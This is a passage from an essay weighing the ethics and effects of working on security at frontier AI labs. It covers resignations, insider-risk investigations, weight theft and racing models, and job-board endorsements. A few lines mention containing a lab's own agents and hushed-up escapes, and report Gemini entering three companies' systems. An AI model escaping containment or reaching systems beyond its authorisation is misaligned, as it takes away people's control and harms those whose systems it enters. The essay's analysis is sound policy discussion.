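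A more recent resignation suggests that the pressure affects even people who see the danger clearly. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. According to Reporter, a Greek news site that drew on *The Wall Street Journal*, he found its efforts sincere but concluded that no company could build such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

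Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though they largely agreed about the danger. An engineer can thus come to accept the lab's view that there is no better option without becoming any less afraid.

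Coxon's resignation has also been reported as a complaint about security, apparently through a misreading. РБК-Украина's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*, a Ukrainian report on the Cathedral intrusion, states that a developer quit because Anthropic discussed critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack. But in the translations of Coxon's posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* and Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he says that nobody should start such a gamble from a private company's Slack. He was objecting to a company making that decision alone, whatever software it used. His case is evidence about the culture at two labs, but it doesn't show that Anthropic neglects its security.

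РБК-Украина also reports a point in favour of Anthropic's security staff. The company says its monitoring had detected some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

Security work may distort a person's judgement. Someone who looks for leaks every week could start to see any contact with outsiders as a threat, and someone responsible for containing a model has a personal reason to describe an escape as minor. Google's head of security engineering said that Gemini had "acted appropriately" after it entered three companies' systems. That may have been an honest technical opinion, but it was also the most convenient one for Google. A candidate who finds the remark shocking now might not after five years in the same department.

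Resignations can't show how common this is. People who leave in protest write about it, but staff whose views have drifted may not realise they have, and contented staff with sound judgement have little reason to publish anything.

### Which security jobs depend most on culture

Insider-risk work depends on a lab's culture more than any other security job. In other security jobs, a bad culture mostly wastes the engineer's effort, because managers ignore the advice or cut the project. In insider-risk work, it can make the effort harmful, because a skilled investigator is better at finding the people who talk to auditors. A scrupulous investigator might stop an unfair case by insisting on evidence, but others decide whom to dismiss, so the investigator must be senior enough to be heard. Anyone who distrusts a lab's leaders but considers security jobs there acceptable should therefore make an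 exception for insider-risk work, unless the lab can show who restrains its investigators.

Containing the lab's own agents also depends heavily on safety culture. The engineer has to be able to stop an experiment that researchers want to run, and to report an escape that the company would prefer to keep quiet. Testing how well a model can hack depends on safety culture too, because the findings may delay the model's release. So does protecting weights against a leading state, because it slows the lab's research.

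Engineers who protect the weights from criminals and competitors are less exposed to a poor safety culture. They still need managers to enforce limits on access when a favoured research team asks for an exception, but the lab has its own reasons to back them. Culture matters least for technical controls such as encrypting saved copies of a model, managing keys and securing staff laptops, which keep working under a careless chief executive and after the engineer has left. Security for commercial products depends about as little on culture, because customers pay for it, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe.

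## Whether models that are harder to steal slow the AI race or speed it up

Some people who fear advanced AI think an engineer could do harm even by succeeding at keeping a lab's next model safe from theft by governments. A company or country that can keep a model to itself has more to gain from building it first, so good security might make everyone hurry. Unlike the worries about a lab's culture, this objection applies to careful labs too.

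### What theft does to the prize

Peter Jordan argues in *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that each improvement in security makes racing to build AI more attractive. He imagines two extremes, with the real world in between. If anyone could easily steal any model, training one would bring neither profit nor military advantage, and only a group that thought human-level general AI would be good for everyone might pay for it, as philanthropy. If nobody could ever steal a model, the first company or country to build such AI could dominate the others, so all of them would have a huge incentive to race.

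Another writer on the forum pointed out that theft also makes losing the race less serious, because the losing country can soon steal the winner's model. If it can't, losing is much worse, so it has more reason to race as well. The writer offered this as a plausible side effect and did not claim that securing weights was harmful overall.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same reasoning to discourage racing. A country that races for a lead may lose much of it to spies, even if the spies never get the weights, so the lead is worth less than it seems. The paper allows that developers might, with AI's help, learn to prevent such theft reliably. This reason for restraint would then disappear, as Jordan fears.

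Jordan's extreme cases don't show what a small improvement in security would do. If a lab can keep out criminal gangs but not leading states, a government can still expect to gain about as much from winning the AI race as before. The objection therefore applies mainly to the top of RAND's scale, where labs try to stop states.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the prize matters by modeling three equal labs racing from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures Gan borrows from a published scenario. If a head start did half as much for a lab's chances of winning the market, each lab would cut the share of its computing power devoted to research from 50% to 8%. The race would take 29 months,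 and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. If all the labs published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. The race would then take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

These results support Jordan's argument, because theft also makes a head start less valuable. But Gan doesn't study theft, and a thief learns the leader's secrets while keeping its own. Theft can also bring another competitor to the frontier. In the same model, a fourth equal lab shortens the race to less than 15 months and raises the chance of catastrophe to 81%. A thief with little computing power would have a smaller effect. Theft therefore slows the race when it mainly makes a head start less valuable, and speeds it up when it mainly adds a competitor.

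### Why investors pay for models that states can steal

Jordan noticed that the argument implies nobody should be investing much in models, since states could almost certainly steal them from the leading labs already. Yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round with the explicit goal of building human-level general AI. Jordan couldn't explain this, and found it just as mysterious that anyone pays to build models and then gives them away.

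A spy agency that steals a model probably won't take the lab's customers. It will probably use the model quietly, and a company that openly sold a stolen one would invite lawsuits and sanctions. Customers also pay for computing power, support and the next version, which a thief doesn't get by copying the weights. Investors can therefore keep most of the revenue even if the model is stolen. They have acted as if this were true, since OpenAI could plan its huge share sale with security too weak to keep out a highly capable state. Protecting the weights from such states would probably not attract much more of this kind of investment.

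Jordan's argument fits governments better, because they want the lead itself. Even so, the usual advice to a government whose labs leak is to improve security and keep building. In 2026, IFP, an American think tank, published 23 recommendations on the automation of AI research. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, one of their aims is to extend the American lead so that the country has more time to manage the risks. IFP wants the government to write guidelines for protecting weights from theft, and Congress to ensure that the country has enough electricity and data centres. If Washington followed this advice, security would improve and the build-up would speed up, but the better security would not cause the faster build-up.

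### Whether rivals should see each other's models

Habryka, whose draft warning about OpenAI had exempted computer security, was less sure about it in a separate thread on the forum LessWrong. Countries also race out of fear. A government that suspects its rival has a decisive model, but can't check, will hurry in case it does. If it could steal the rival's model, it would know whether the suspicion was right. Habryka guessed that the best outcome was for major nations to have access to each other's models, but was unsure whether protecting models made the race better or worse overall.

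Habryka's example has two equally matched rivals who each see a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be terrible, each invests more to be safe. Each then sees the other investing more, becomes alarmed and invests even more. Nuclear powers avoid some of this by checking how many warheads the other side has.

Another participant replied that stealing a model gives you the model, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't give you any warheads. An AI that can do research also helps to build the next AI, while warheads don't help much in making more warheads. A country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from more, but a country that obtains a powerful model and doesn't develop it further may fall behind one that does. Habryka thought computing power would probably matter more than weights, which would make the nuclear comparison a fair one, but agreed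 that it was "very scary" for more of the world's computers to be running the best model to do AI research.

Rivals might be able to learn enough about each other's AI without stealing anything. A lab could let a foreign government send questions to its model, but, as Habryka objected, the government couldn't tell whether the lab had weakened the model or had a better one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying an international agreement on AI. For finding hidden computing facilities, six include satellites, five include monitoring power consumption and five include protecting whistleblowers. Only two include signals intelligence or hacking, which a lab's security team would try to block. However, satellites and power monitoring reveal more about how much computing power a country has than about what its best model can do.

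Inspectors inside the labs could report on the models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that risk a disaster ruinous to both if either gets ahead of safety research. Each firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, so either could build a lead in secret. When the danger from racing is moderate, the firms can keep to the slower pace only if the delay before they see each other's progress is short enough. The length of the delay doesn't matter when the danger is low, because the firms race anyway, or when the danger is high enough that they can hold back regardless. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, working inside the firms, could shorten or remove the delay. The evaluators could do this without making the weights easier to steal.

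But more openness isn't always better. In an earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), slow and unreliable news about a rival can keep both firms racing until disaster, because neither expects the other to respond in time if it stops. Faster news can also tempt each firm to wait until the other has stopped. Clark explains that if the firms trust each other only moderately, a little more transparency can therefore keep them from stopping early, and only very fast detection makes an early stop possible again. If they trust each other too little, they race however much they can see of each other's work.

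An agreement to pause may also be harder to keep if theft has made the rivals equal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) considers a follower six months behind the leader with much less computing power. If both agree to pause and the follower cheats, it needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has time to notice and restart. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If two countries have equally good models, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately, and an agreement can hold only if a short lead isn't decisive. This counts against Habryka's preferred outcome, in which the major nations have each other's models.

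Habryka's fear is therefore a good reason to let rivals check what a lab has built, but a weak reason to leave the weights exposed. That conclusion depends on the lab agreeing to be checked. A secretive lab might secure its weights and also use its insider-risk team against the whistleblowers whom five of the eight proposals would protect.

### tlevin's example

In the same thread, tlevin gave a numerical example to show why a theft would make the race worse. Developer X has a model that can do about 90% of the tasks in AI research. At full speed, X can use it to train a much better model in 4 months, then use that model to train a more or less superintelligent one in another 4. Rival Y has a fifth of X's computing power. If Y steals X's current model, each step takes Y five times as long, so Y needs 40 months in total, while X needs 8.

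In tlevin's scenario, X could go slowly if it knew this, but neither side does. X thinks each of its own steps will take 2 to 8 months and each of Y's could take 5 to 80. In the worst case, Y might have superintelligence in only 5 months, so X rushes. If Y had not stolen the model, it would have needed about 18 months, and at least 12, to build one as good. X could then count on 12 + 5 = 17 months. It needs at most 8 months at full speed, so it could use more than half of its computing power for safety and have an extra year to negotiate with Y.

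The calculation mistakenly uses 5 months, which is X's fastest estimate for one of Y's steps, but Y has to take two. tlevin makes the same mistake with Y's estimate of X's time, giving it as 1 to 16 months when two steps would take 2 to 32. The table corrects X's figures.

| Time before Y could have superintelligence | tlevin's cautious figure | Corrected cautious figure | Corrected central figure |
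|---|---|---|---|
| Y steals X's model | 5 months | 10 months | 40 months |
| Y has to build its own | 17 months | 22 months | 58 months |

(Doubling the fastest estimate is rough too, since Y would have to be lucky twice.)

The correction weakens the example but doesn't overturn it. In the cautious case, protecting the weights still gains X 12 months. But X might not feel beaten after a theft, because it can expect to finish in 8 months and has 10. That leaves a fifth of its computing power for safety, compared with nearly two-thirds if the weights are secure. On the central figures, X has 32 months to spare even after the theft. So tlevin's example, like Habryka's, depends on rivals who are uncertain and plan for the worst, and better verification would calm X too.

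The example also assumes that a fifth of the computing power means a fifth of the speed. In Gan's models, four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research. By that rule, Y would need about 18 months after the theft rather than 40, or less than 5 in X's cautious estimate. The less computing power matters, the more a stolen model helps a rival that has less of it, and the stronger tlevin's case for security becomes. Someone who thinks computing power is nearly all that matters, as Habryka was inclined to, should worry less about the theft.

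tlevin's 18 months look long today. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. Mahmood, testifying before a House committee on competition with China, said about seven months. If Y were seven months behind and X's uncertainty shrank in proportion, secure weights would gain X just under 5 months in the cautious case instead of 12. X would have about 15 months in all and could still give nearly half of its computing power to safety.

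Those estimates may understate what security could achieve. Mahmood blames the narrow gap partly on a state-backed Chinese campaign to extract and steal American technology. If that is right, stopping the copying would widen the lead. But much of the copying is distillation, which guarding the weights doesn't prevent. Gekker and colleagues warn that stolen weights could erase "potentially years" of advantage and make the race worse, though the current lead seems to be shorter than that.

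### Thieves who are not in the race

A terrorist group or a small state that steals a model isn't trying to reach superintelligence first. Habryka thought such thieves were not very dangerous, because using the model for serious harm would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, which is hard to hide. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives this some support. If labs improve models mainly by letting them compute for longer on each question, a thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer, and at large scale the answers would cost far more than the training did.

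A critic in the thread replied that a biological weapon doesn't require large scale. A powerful model might produce a recipe with little computing power, and the thief would then no longer need the model. Habryka answered that even this would be a much smaller disaster than AI wiping out humanity. Even if so, that is no reason to leave the weights where terrorists could steal them. Jordan, too, accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who mainly fears misuse. Keeping small groups out barely changes what the great powers are racing for, so someone who fully accepts the racing objection can still support this part of the work.

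### When strong security arrives

Another participant in the LessWrong thread thought Habryka was asking the wrong question. Labs or governments will probably secure the most powerful models at some point, this person argued, so the important question is when. In their example, a lab builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, because it wants to make money and the risk of theft doesn't deter it. China steals the model immediately, and the American government locks the lab down only after the theft. All later models are secure, but China uses the stolen one to speed up its research, so the United States races to build much smarter systems to stay ahead.

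In this case, security improves too late to prevent a theft that adds another competitor to the race. The improvement then gives developers more reason to race for the next model, because they can expect to keep it from rivals. If the lab had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

Unprepared labs might have to stop and build their defences, which would amount to a pause. The example's author doubted that they would stop, especially if progress was fast. Even if they did, the pause might come too early, before they had the powerful AI that would make it most useful for safety research.

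Habryka replied that strong security may never arrive, because protecting weights from a leading state would be an unprecedented achievement, especially if the model is connected to the internet or thousands of people have access to it. Brundage tried to answer this pessimism. Habryka's point also weakens the racing objection, because security work that never stops a state can't make the race more worthwhile for states. The objection applies only if defences are good enough to change what governments expect to gain, and defences that good would also give the leader the extra months in tlevin's example.

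Hardware, buildings and vetted staff take years to arrange, so the argument favours joining a team that is working on them now. It is a much weaker reason to take a job patching the defences of a model that the lab will replace in six months.

### What a reckless leader does with a longer lead

In tlevin's example, X uses the extra time for safety research and negotiation. A leader that didn't care about safety would work at full speed and finish in 8 months, whether Y was 10 months away or 22. The leader wouldn't use the extra year the security team had gained for it, and the team might even have done harm by removing the only rival strong enough to restrain the leader.

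tlevin saw this problem and relied on publicity to solve it. If the world learned what X was doing almost as it happened, the pressure on X to make commitments about safety and power-sharing would be enormous. tlevin worried much more about an X that worked in secret and tried to seize power. Someone who fears such a seizure more than they fear uncontrollable AI should probably want more developers at the frontier, tlevin conceded, and would have less reason to stop theft.

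In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when two countries race at full speed. It drops to 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research. Halving the rate at which the leader's knowledge reaches the follower, which Gan treats as a stand-in for better protection of research ideas, lowers the chance by another 4.4 percentage points. It also lets the leader pause for about three months longer without losing its lead, and using those months lowers the chance by a further 6.9 points. All of these gains assume a leader willing to pause, and by far the largest comes from the pause itself, which a security engineer can't order.

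A careful leader might not be able to use the time either, because it has rivals at home. tlevin's X has only one competitor, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are close to one another without stealing anything. If one of them spent a year on safety, the others could overtake it. In Gan's three-lab model, when one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. This reduces risk by only 27% as much as a rule binding all three would. No such rule exists. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

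Models that are harder to steal could help governments slow the race. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Such a deal would require models that outsiders can't simply copy and train further in secret, and those defences would have to exist before the deal was signed. An engineer at a reckless lab might reasonably build them for that purpose, even while expecting the lab's present leaders to waste any lead they get. That engineer would be betting that a government will step in before the lab builds superintelligence. Someone who thinks that unlikely has much less reason to protect the lab's weights from states.

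## What the lab gains from the hire besides protection

An engineer who builds defences in the hope that a government will one day need them helps the lab in the meantime, and not only by protecting it from thieves. The lab looks more responsible when it employs people outsiders respect. It gains a scarce skill, and good staff attract more good staff. It also comes closer to meeting the security conditions for winning a contract or building a stronger model. Someone who thinks the lab is doing great harm should count these benefits against the job, which then has to do enough good to outweigh them.

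### A more responsible image

Remmelt (2024) argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that looking serious about safety helps labs lobby politicians, sell to consumers and recruit idealistic people to build more capable models. Remmelt was writing about safety research, but a politician who hears that a lab has hired a famous cryptographer may also conclude that sensible people are in charge, even though the cryptographer has no say in what the lab trains or releases.

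This kind of safetywashing doesn't require anyone to lie. Raemon pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell apart a team whose work on today's models will help control much stronger ones, a team that wrongly believes it will, and a team that uses the word "alignment" for publicity. Security is harder to fake, because a spy either gets the weights or doesn't. But a lab can truthfully say its security is excellent and get credit for being careful in general, even if the models it guards are dangerous in its own hands.

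Anthropic recently got some good publicity from security work. The prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October 2026, included among the risks to investors a delay of more than a month in training a new model, made to better protect its weights against theft. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in an essay that also proposed laws to slow the whole industry. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats these as the same delay, presented first as a risk and then as leadership on safety. Its author believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that nobody outside the company can check the dates. Security wasn't the only reason for the delay, since Amodei also cited better alignment. The press still linked the delay to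 his call for laws, as in the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

An adviser who recommends a lab's security jobs can also improve the lab's image. In a comment on Raemon's post, calebp worried that people who saw OpenAI on the job board would assume the recommendation extended to its other jobs, an assumption calebp thought would be sensible for most employers on the board.

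### Skilled people and the people they attract

Experienced security engineers are scarce, and a lab that can't hire enough of them has to use its own people. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. If enough specialists had joined from outside, some of those people could have kept making the models more capable. Hiring a security engineer may therefore also speed up model development by freeing other staff to work on it.

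The exchange is probably far from one for one. Some of the reassigned staff moved to alignment work, which an engineer from a bank couldn't have done in their place. A researcher who trains models is also a poor substitute for someone who has spent ten years guarding encryption keys. The two are most interchangeable in jobs such as repairing the lab's own code. Anthropic did a lot of this work, finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

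A lab's reputation for safety can also recruit people who make its models stronger. Jacob Coxon went to Anthropic for its reputation for safety and trained models there, though there is no sign that Anthropic's security team influenced his decision. The State of AI describes Anthropic's willingness to name the dangers of AI as part of its brand and commercially useful.

### Permission to sell and to build

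Some customers won't buy without proof of security. The American government approves cloud services for federal use through a programme called FedRAMP. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer platform had received FedRAMP's Moderate authorisation. OpenAI advertises the approval to government buyers alongside a deal with no platform fee and half off eligible usage. The discount lowers what OpenAI earns at first, but civilian agencies can now use its models with their own internal data.

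An engineer who guards model weights does little to help a lab win customers who care about security. FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise on a list of priority services, citing demand from more than five large agencies and a guarantee that the service keeps customers' data separate and protected. Meeting that guarantee is mostly the job of those who secure a lab's commercial products, though some systems, such as those that check who is logging in, may protect both customer data and weights. Business customers also care about security, and labs have a lot of revenue to lose. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September.

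The labs set their own conditions for stronger models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with High capability before deploying it. If a model reaches the next level, Critical, during development, the framework requires safeguards at that stage, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a High rating triggers security controls in all three main categories of danger. For biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before release. For AI self-improvement, AI Lab Watch lists only security controls. A model is rated High in that category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would. So when a model could greatly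 speed up AI research, the security team may be able to meet OpenAI's main condition for going ahead.

Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it wants to meet before it trains its next generation of models, and moved the start of training from November to January. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by then, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers and growing revenue. Security staff who finish their work on time therefore help the company start training the model it needs commercially.

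How much this should trouble an engineer depends on who can waive the condition. A lab can't waive a government's rules, so good security wins it federal business whatever its safety culture. But a lab can waive conditions it sets for itself. Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied in January, and the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads its safety framework as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. OpenAI's leaders can reject what their safety advisers recommend. A reckless lab that was short of security staff would probably lower its standards and train the model anyway. In that case, the engineer's work would not be what allowed the training, and it would at least make the model better protected. Security staff speed up training mainly at a lab that would otherwise have waited, and a lab willing to wait deserves less distrust.

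Amodei's proposed laws would require companies to assess their security before training a new frontier model, Mathur reports, and would let regulators block training if they found the risks unacceptable. Even a reckless lab would then need good security to proceed, and a shortage of engineers could delay it. That would give people who want AI development to stop a stronger reason to refuse the work. But managers would also have to listen to the security team, so people who want development to continue more safely would have a stronger reason to accept.

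### The tobacco comparison

In a draft warning that likened OpenAI to a large tobacco company, Habryka allowed that people might work there to reduce the harm the company does, or to help it make less harmful and more competitive products. Habryka exempted security and safety jobs from the advice to stay away without explaining why, but the exemption wasn't necessarily a recommendation. A day earlier, in the same thread under Raemon's post, Habryka had rejected the view that safety jobs at OpenAI were strong opportunities, because of the agreements that kept staff from criticising the company.

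Owen Cotton-Barratt couldn't endorse Habryka's wording of the comparison and rewrote it to say only that the comparison might be appropriate. Rohin Shah then objected that the new paragraph would apply equally well to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The comparison with working at a tobacco company suits some lab jobs. A chemist who makes cigarettes slightly less harmful may help the company sell more of them, much as alignment research made chatbots more useful. But the comparison fits poorly for guarding model weights. If someone steals a cigarette recipe, the company loses money and smokers are hardly worse off, but someone who steals a powerful model could harm people who never dealt with the lab.

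Security staff also do less for a company's image than a tobacco company's doctors would. The public might believe a doctor who said the cigarettes were safe, but wouldn't look to a night watchman for that assurance. Habryka's exemption is therefore reasonable for engineers who keep thieves out. It is harder to defend for prominent security experts whom a lab sends to talk to journalists and lawmakers, because they lend the lab credibility as the doctors would.

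Jeff Kaufman argued, also under Raemon's post, that an organisation can do a lot of net harm and still have a job in which the right person does a lot of good. Elizabeth objected that OpenAI had used pay its staff had already earned as leverage over them. She argued that people can see low pay before they accept a job, but they can't trust a company that lies about the terms to keep any deal. Kaufman agreed that this counted against OpenAI but didn't think it ruled out working there.

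Elizabeth's objection matters for security jobs because the case for taking one assumes that the lab will keep the job as described. Kaufman's principle doesn't reduce the harm of giving the lab standing and talent. An engineer who accepts the principle still has to weigh that harm against the good the job does, but needn't refuse the job simply because of who is offering it.

### Leaving the lab to find its own staff

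Raemon wanted OpenAI to find its own security staff, suspecting that the company had turned the movement into "a lukewarm ally it could exploit". Raemon hoped to put pressure on OpenAI by ending the free help, but did not want to end all diplomatic and intellectual contact.

Pressure works best with a demand the other side could meet. Another safety team or a promise to support regulation would not have reassured Raemon, because OpenAI could do the minimum needed to look good. Raemon would have reconsidered if Sam Altman had left or, to a lesser degree, if senior leaders had admitted what had gone wrong and held Altman accountable. Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought a public commitment by AI safety societies at elite universities might carry more weight than anything 80,000 Hours did. But Leong saw no demand OpenAI was likely to satisfy while Altman remained.

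Ben Millwood doubted that OpenAI would notice, so he concluded that whoever runs the job board should do whatever has the best direct consequences. Raemon conceded the point about leverage but still cared about the movement's own judgement. The labs' size supports Millwood's doubt. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so one engineer who refuses to join leaves it about 0.02% smaller. A boycott by most of the security profession would have a larger effect, but nobody in the thread could organise one.

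A boycott of security jobs is especially harmful because it would put pressure on the lab by leaving its models easier to steal, and many of the victims of a theft would be outside the company. The lab might not notice any effect until someone had copied the model, if it noticed at all, whereas it would know it was losing sales if salespeople refused to work there.

Anthropic's reassignments suggest a better argument for a boycott. If a lab that took security seriously couldn't hire security specialists, it would have to take researchers off its next model to do the work, which would slow it down without anyone having to persuade its leaders. But the labs people most want to boycott are the ones that don't take security seriously, and they would carry on with weaker protection.

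### Critics who reject every job at a lab

Most of the reasons Remmelt gave against safety research at the labs don't apply to guarding weights. One was that nobody can invent general methods of containing AI systems as fast as other engineers make those systems more complex and connect them to more things. If true, that would discourage someone who hopes to contain a lab's own agents, but it wouldn't make a file of weights harder to protect. Remmelt also warned that tools for inspecting and aligning models help labs turn them into products, and that research into dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. Encrypting weights does neither, though the second warning does apply to research into AI's hacking abilities.

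Two of Remmelt's reasons apply better to security jobs. Managers under competitive pressure can order any employee to do work they never signed up for. Security work can also help a lab look responsible, although probably less than safety research does, because a lab can publish an attractive picture of a model's inner workings but must keep most of its defences secret.

Derek Shiller asked in reply whether it would be better if nobody at the labs worked on safety. Remmelt answered that where such work was close to ceremonial, the labs should not hire for it and should tell the public openly that they were scaling up recklessly. This answer is hard to accept for security. A lab that admitted it had no safety research would at least be honest, and the public might demand action, but admitting that it had no security, though just as honest, would also invite theft.

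Shiller also saw some value in ceremonial jobs, because insiders can keep track of what a lab is doing, discuss the dangers with colleagues over lunch, leave a paper trail of their concerns and expose recklessness. For Remmelt, the last of these was decisive. The employees' presence might do more good than harm if some of them blew the whistle, but Remmelt saw little sign that they would. Security engineers are among the first to learn of a break-in, so they may have more to report than most employees.

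Commenting on Raemon's post, Geoffrey Miller gave two reasons for opposing even safety jobs at AI labs. The first was that people had spent a decade joining the labs to influence them from inside, and had failed. This hardly applies to a security engineer, who can encrypt a model without persuading the lab's chief executive of anything. The second was that Miller wanted working in AI to become embarrassing, so that the labs would have less money and talent, and thought the movement could achieve this only by condemning the work without qualification. That reason covers security jobs as much as any other, because each exception makes the industry look more respectable. Whether it is a good reason depends on whether the stigma would slow the labs down before someone stole a dangerous model.

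### How large the gains are

There appears to be no published evidence that hiring security staff has changed any lab's reputation, recruiting success or treatment by policymakers. The existing evidence is about labs' reputations for responsibility in general.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He claims that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. But Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, gives no figures, and doesn't say whether the practice was ever security.

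In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi suspects that candidates may cite a responsible practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, and that other companies then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. If so, responsible practices attract fewer people than Amodei thinks, although rivals might still copy them. That could be an advantage of a strong security team, since a lab known for its security might push competitors to improve theirs. Zvi doubts that this kind of influence is worth it overall, because Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate.

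Labs seem to care what outsiders think of them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects recruiting or relations with regulators. A lab's conduct can also influence the law. In another post on Anthropic's safety framework, Zvi credits the company with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own, an idea that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later made law. But he also accuses Anthropic of breaking promises in the framework that people had relied on. These effects came from a published policy that a whole company stood behind, and a new security hire adds very little to them.

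The stock market's reaction is also inconclusive. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay.

OpenAI's federal authorisation is the best-documented gain, because OpenAI needed it to offer its products for federal work. It shows that security as a whole is worth money to a lab, but not what any one employee contributes.

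A rough calculation suggests how much one hire might speed up permission to train. Suppose the work of 100 people decides whether Anthropic starts training in January or six weeks later. Divided equally, those 42 days come to about ten hours per person. A few people would account for much more, because real work doesn't divide so evenly and a missing specialist could hold up everyone else. But a typical recruit would bring the next model forward by hours, and only if the lab would have waited for the security work before training.

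### Why the argument bears harder on job boards

A lab gains almost no public standing from hiring an unknown engineer. A job board listing shows the lab's name to a much larger audience, most of whom will never work at a lab. In a comment on Raemon's post, Yonatan Cale admitted that he was one of the people who had regularly treated the board as a concrete path to doing good, even though it had always carried disclaimers.

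Cotton-Barratt thought disclaimers would have limited effect, because 80,000 Hours does endorse many of the other employers it lists. Cotton-Barratt would have been more comfortable with the board if a survey had shown that fewer than 10% of visitors took a listing as approval, but nobody in the thread had one. Kaufman, who defended listing good jobs at bad organisations, would have changed position if many readers turned out to be newcomers who ignored disclaimers and assumed that any listed job did good.

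An adviser's mistakes also spread further than an engineer's. Habryka compared the movement to a rating agency and recalled the enormous harm done when people trusted what it said about Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. An engineer who misjudges a lab can resign, but an adviser who changes a listing may never reach the people who formed a good opinion of the lab from the old version.

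The lab's gain in talent also grows with the size of the audience. An engineer brings the lab one person's skill, but a job board may send it new candidates every month, and a movement that treats lab jobs as respectable also influences people it never advises. Miller's stigma also depends far more on what a community says than on where one of its members works.

However, a job board can also do more good than a single engineer, particularly in security, where it may reach skilled people who had never thought of working in AI. The argument about standing and talent is therefore not enough to show that boards should drop these jobs, but it does mean that a board needs a stronger case for listing a job than an engineer needs for taking it. The engineer has to judge only one job and one candidate, while the board has to expect that the sort of person who answers a public listing will do enough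 good in the job to make up for what the lab gains from being listed.

A few engineers are prominent enough to lend a lab credibility, much as a board can. If a celebrated cryptographer or a former government security chief joins a distrusted lab, the news will reach customers and lawmakers who know nothing about the job. Someone that prominent should assume that the lab is hiring them for their reputation as well as their skill.

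## Estimating what one hire changes

If an ordinary engineer turns a lab down, the lab will usually hire someone else. The effect of accepting is therefore only the difference between the engineer's work and what that other person would have done. William MacAskill (2013) illustrates this idea, called replaceability, in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If the next candidate would have saved nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking the job.

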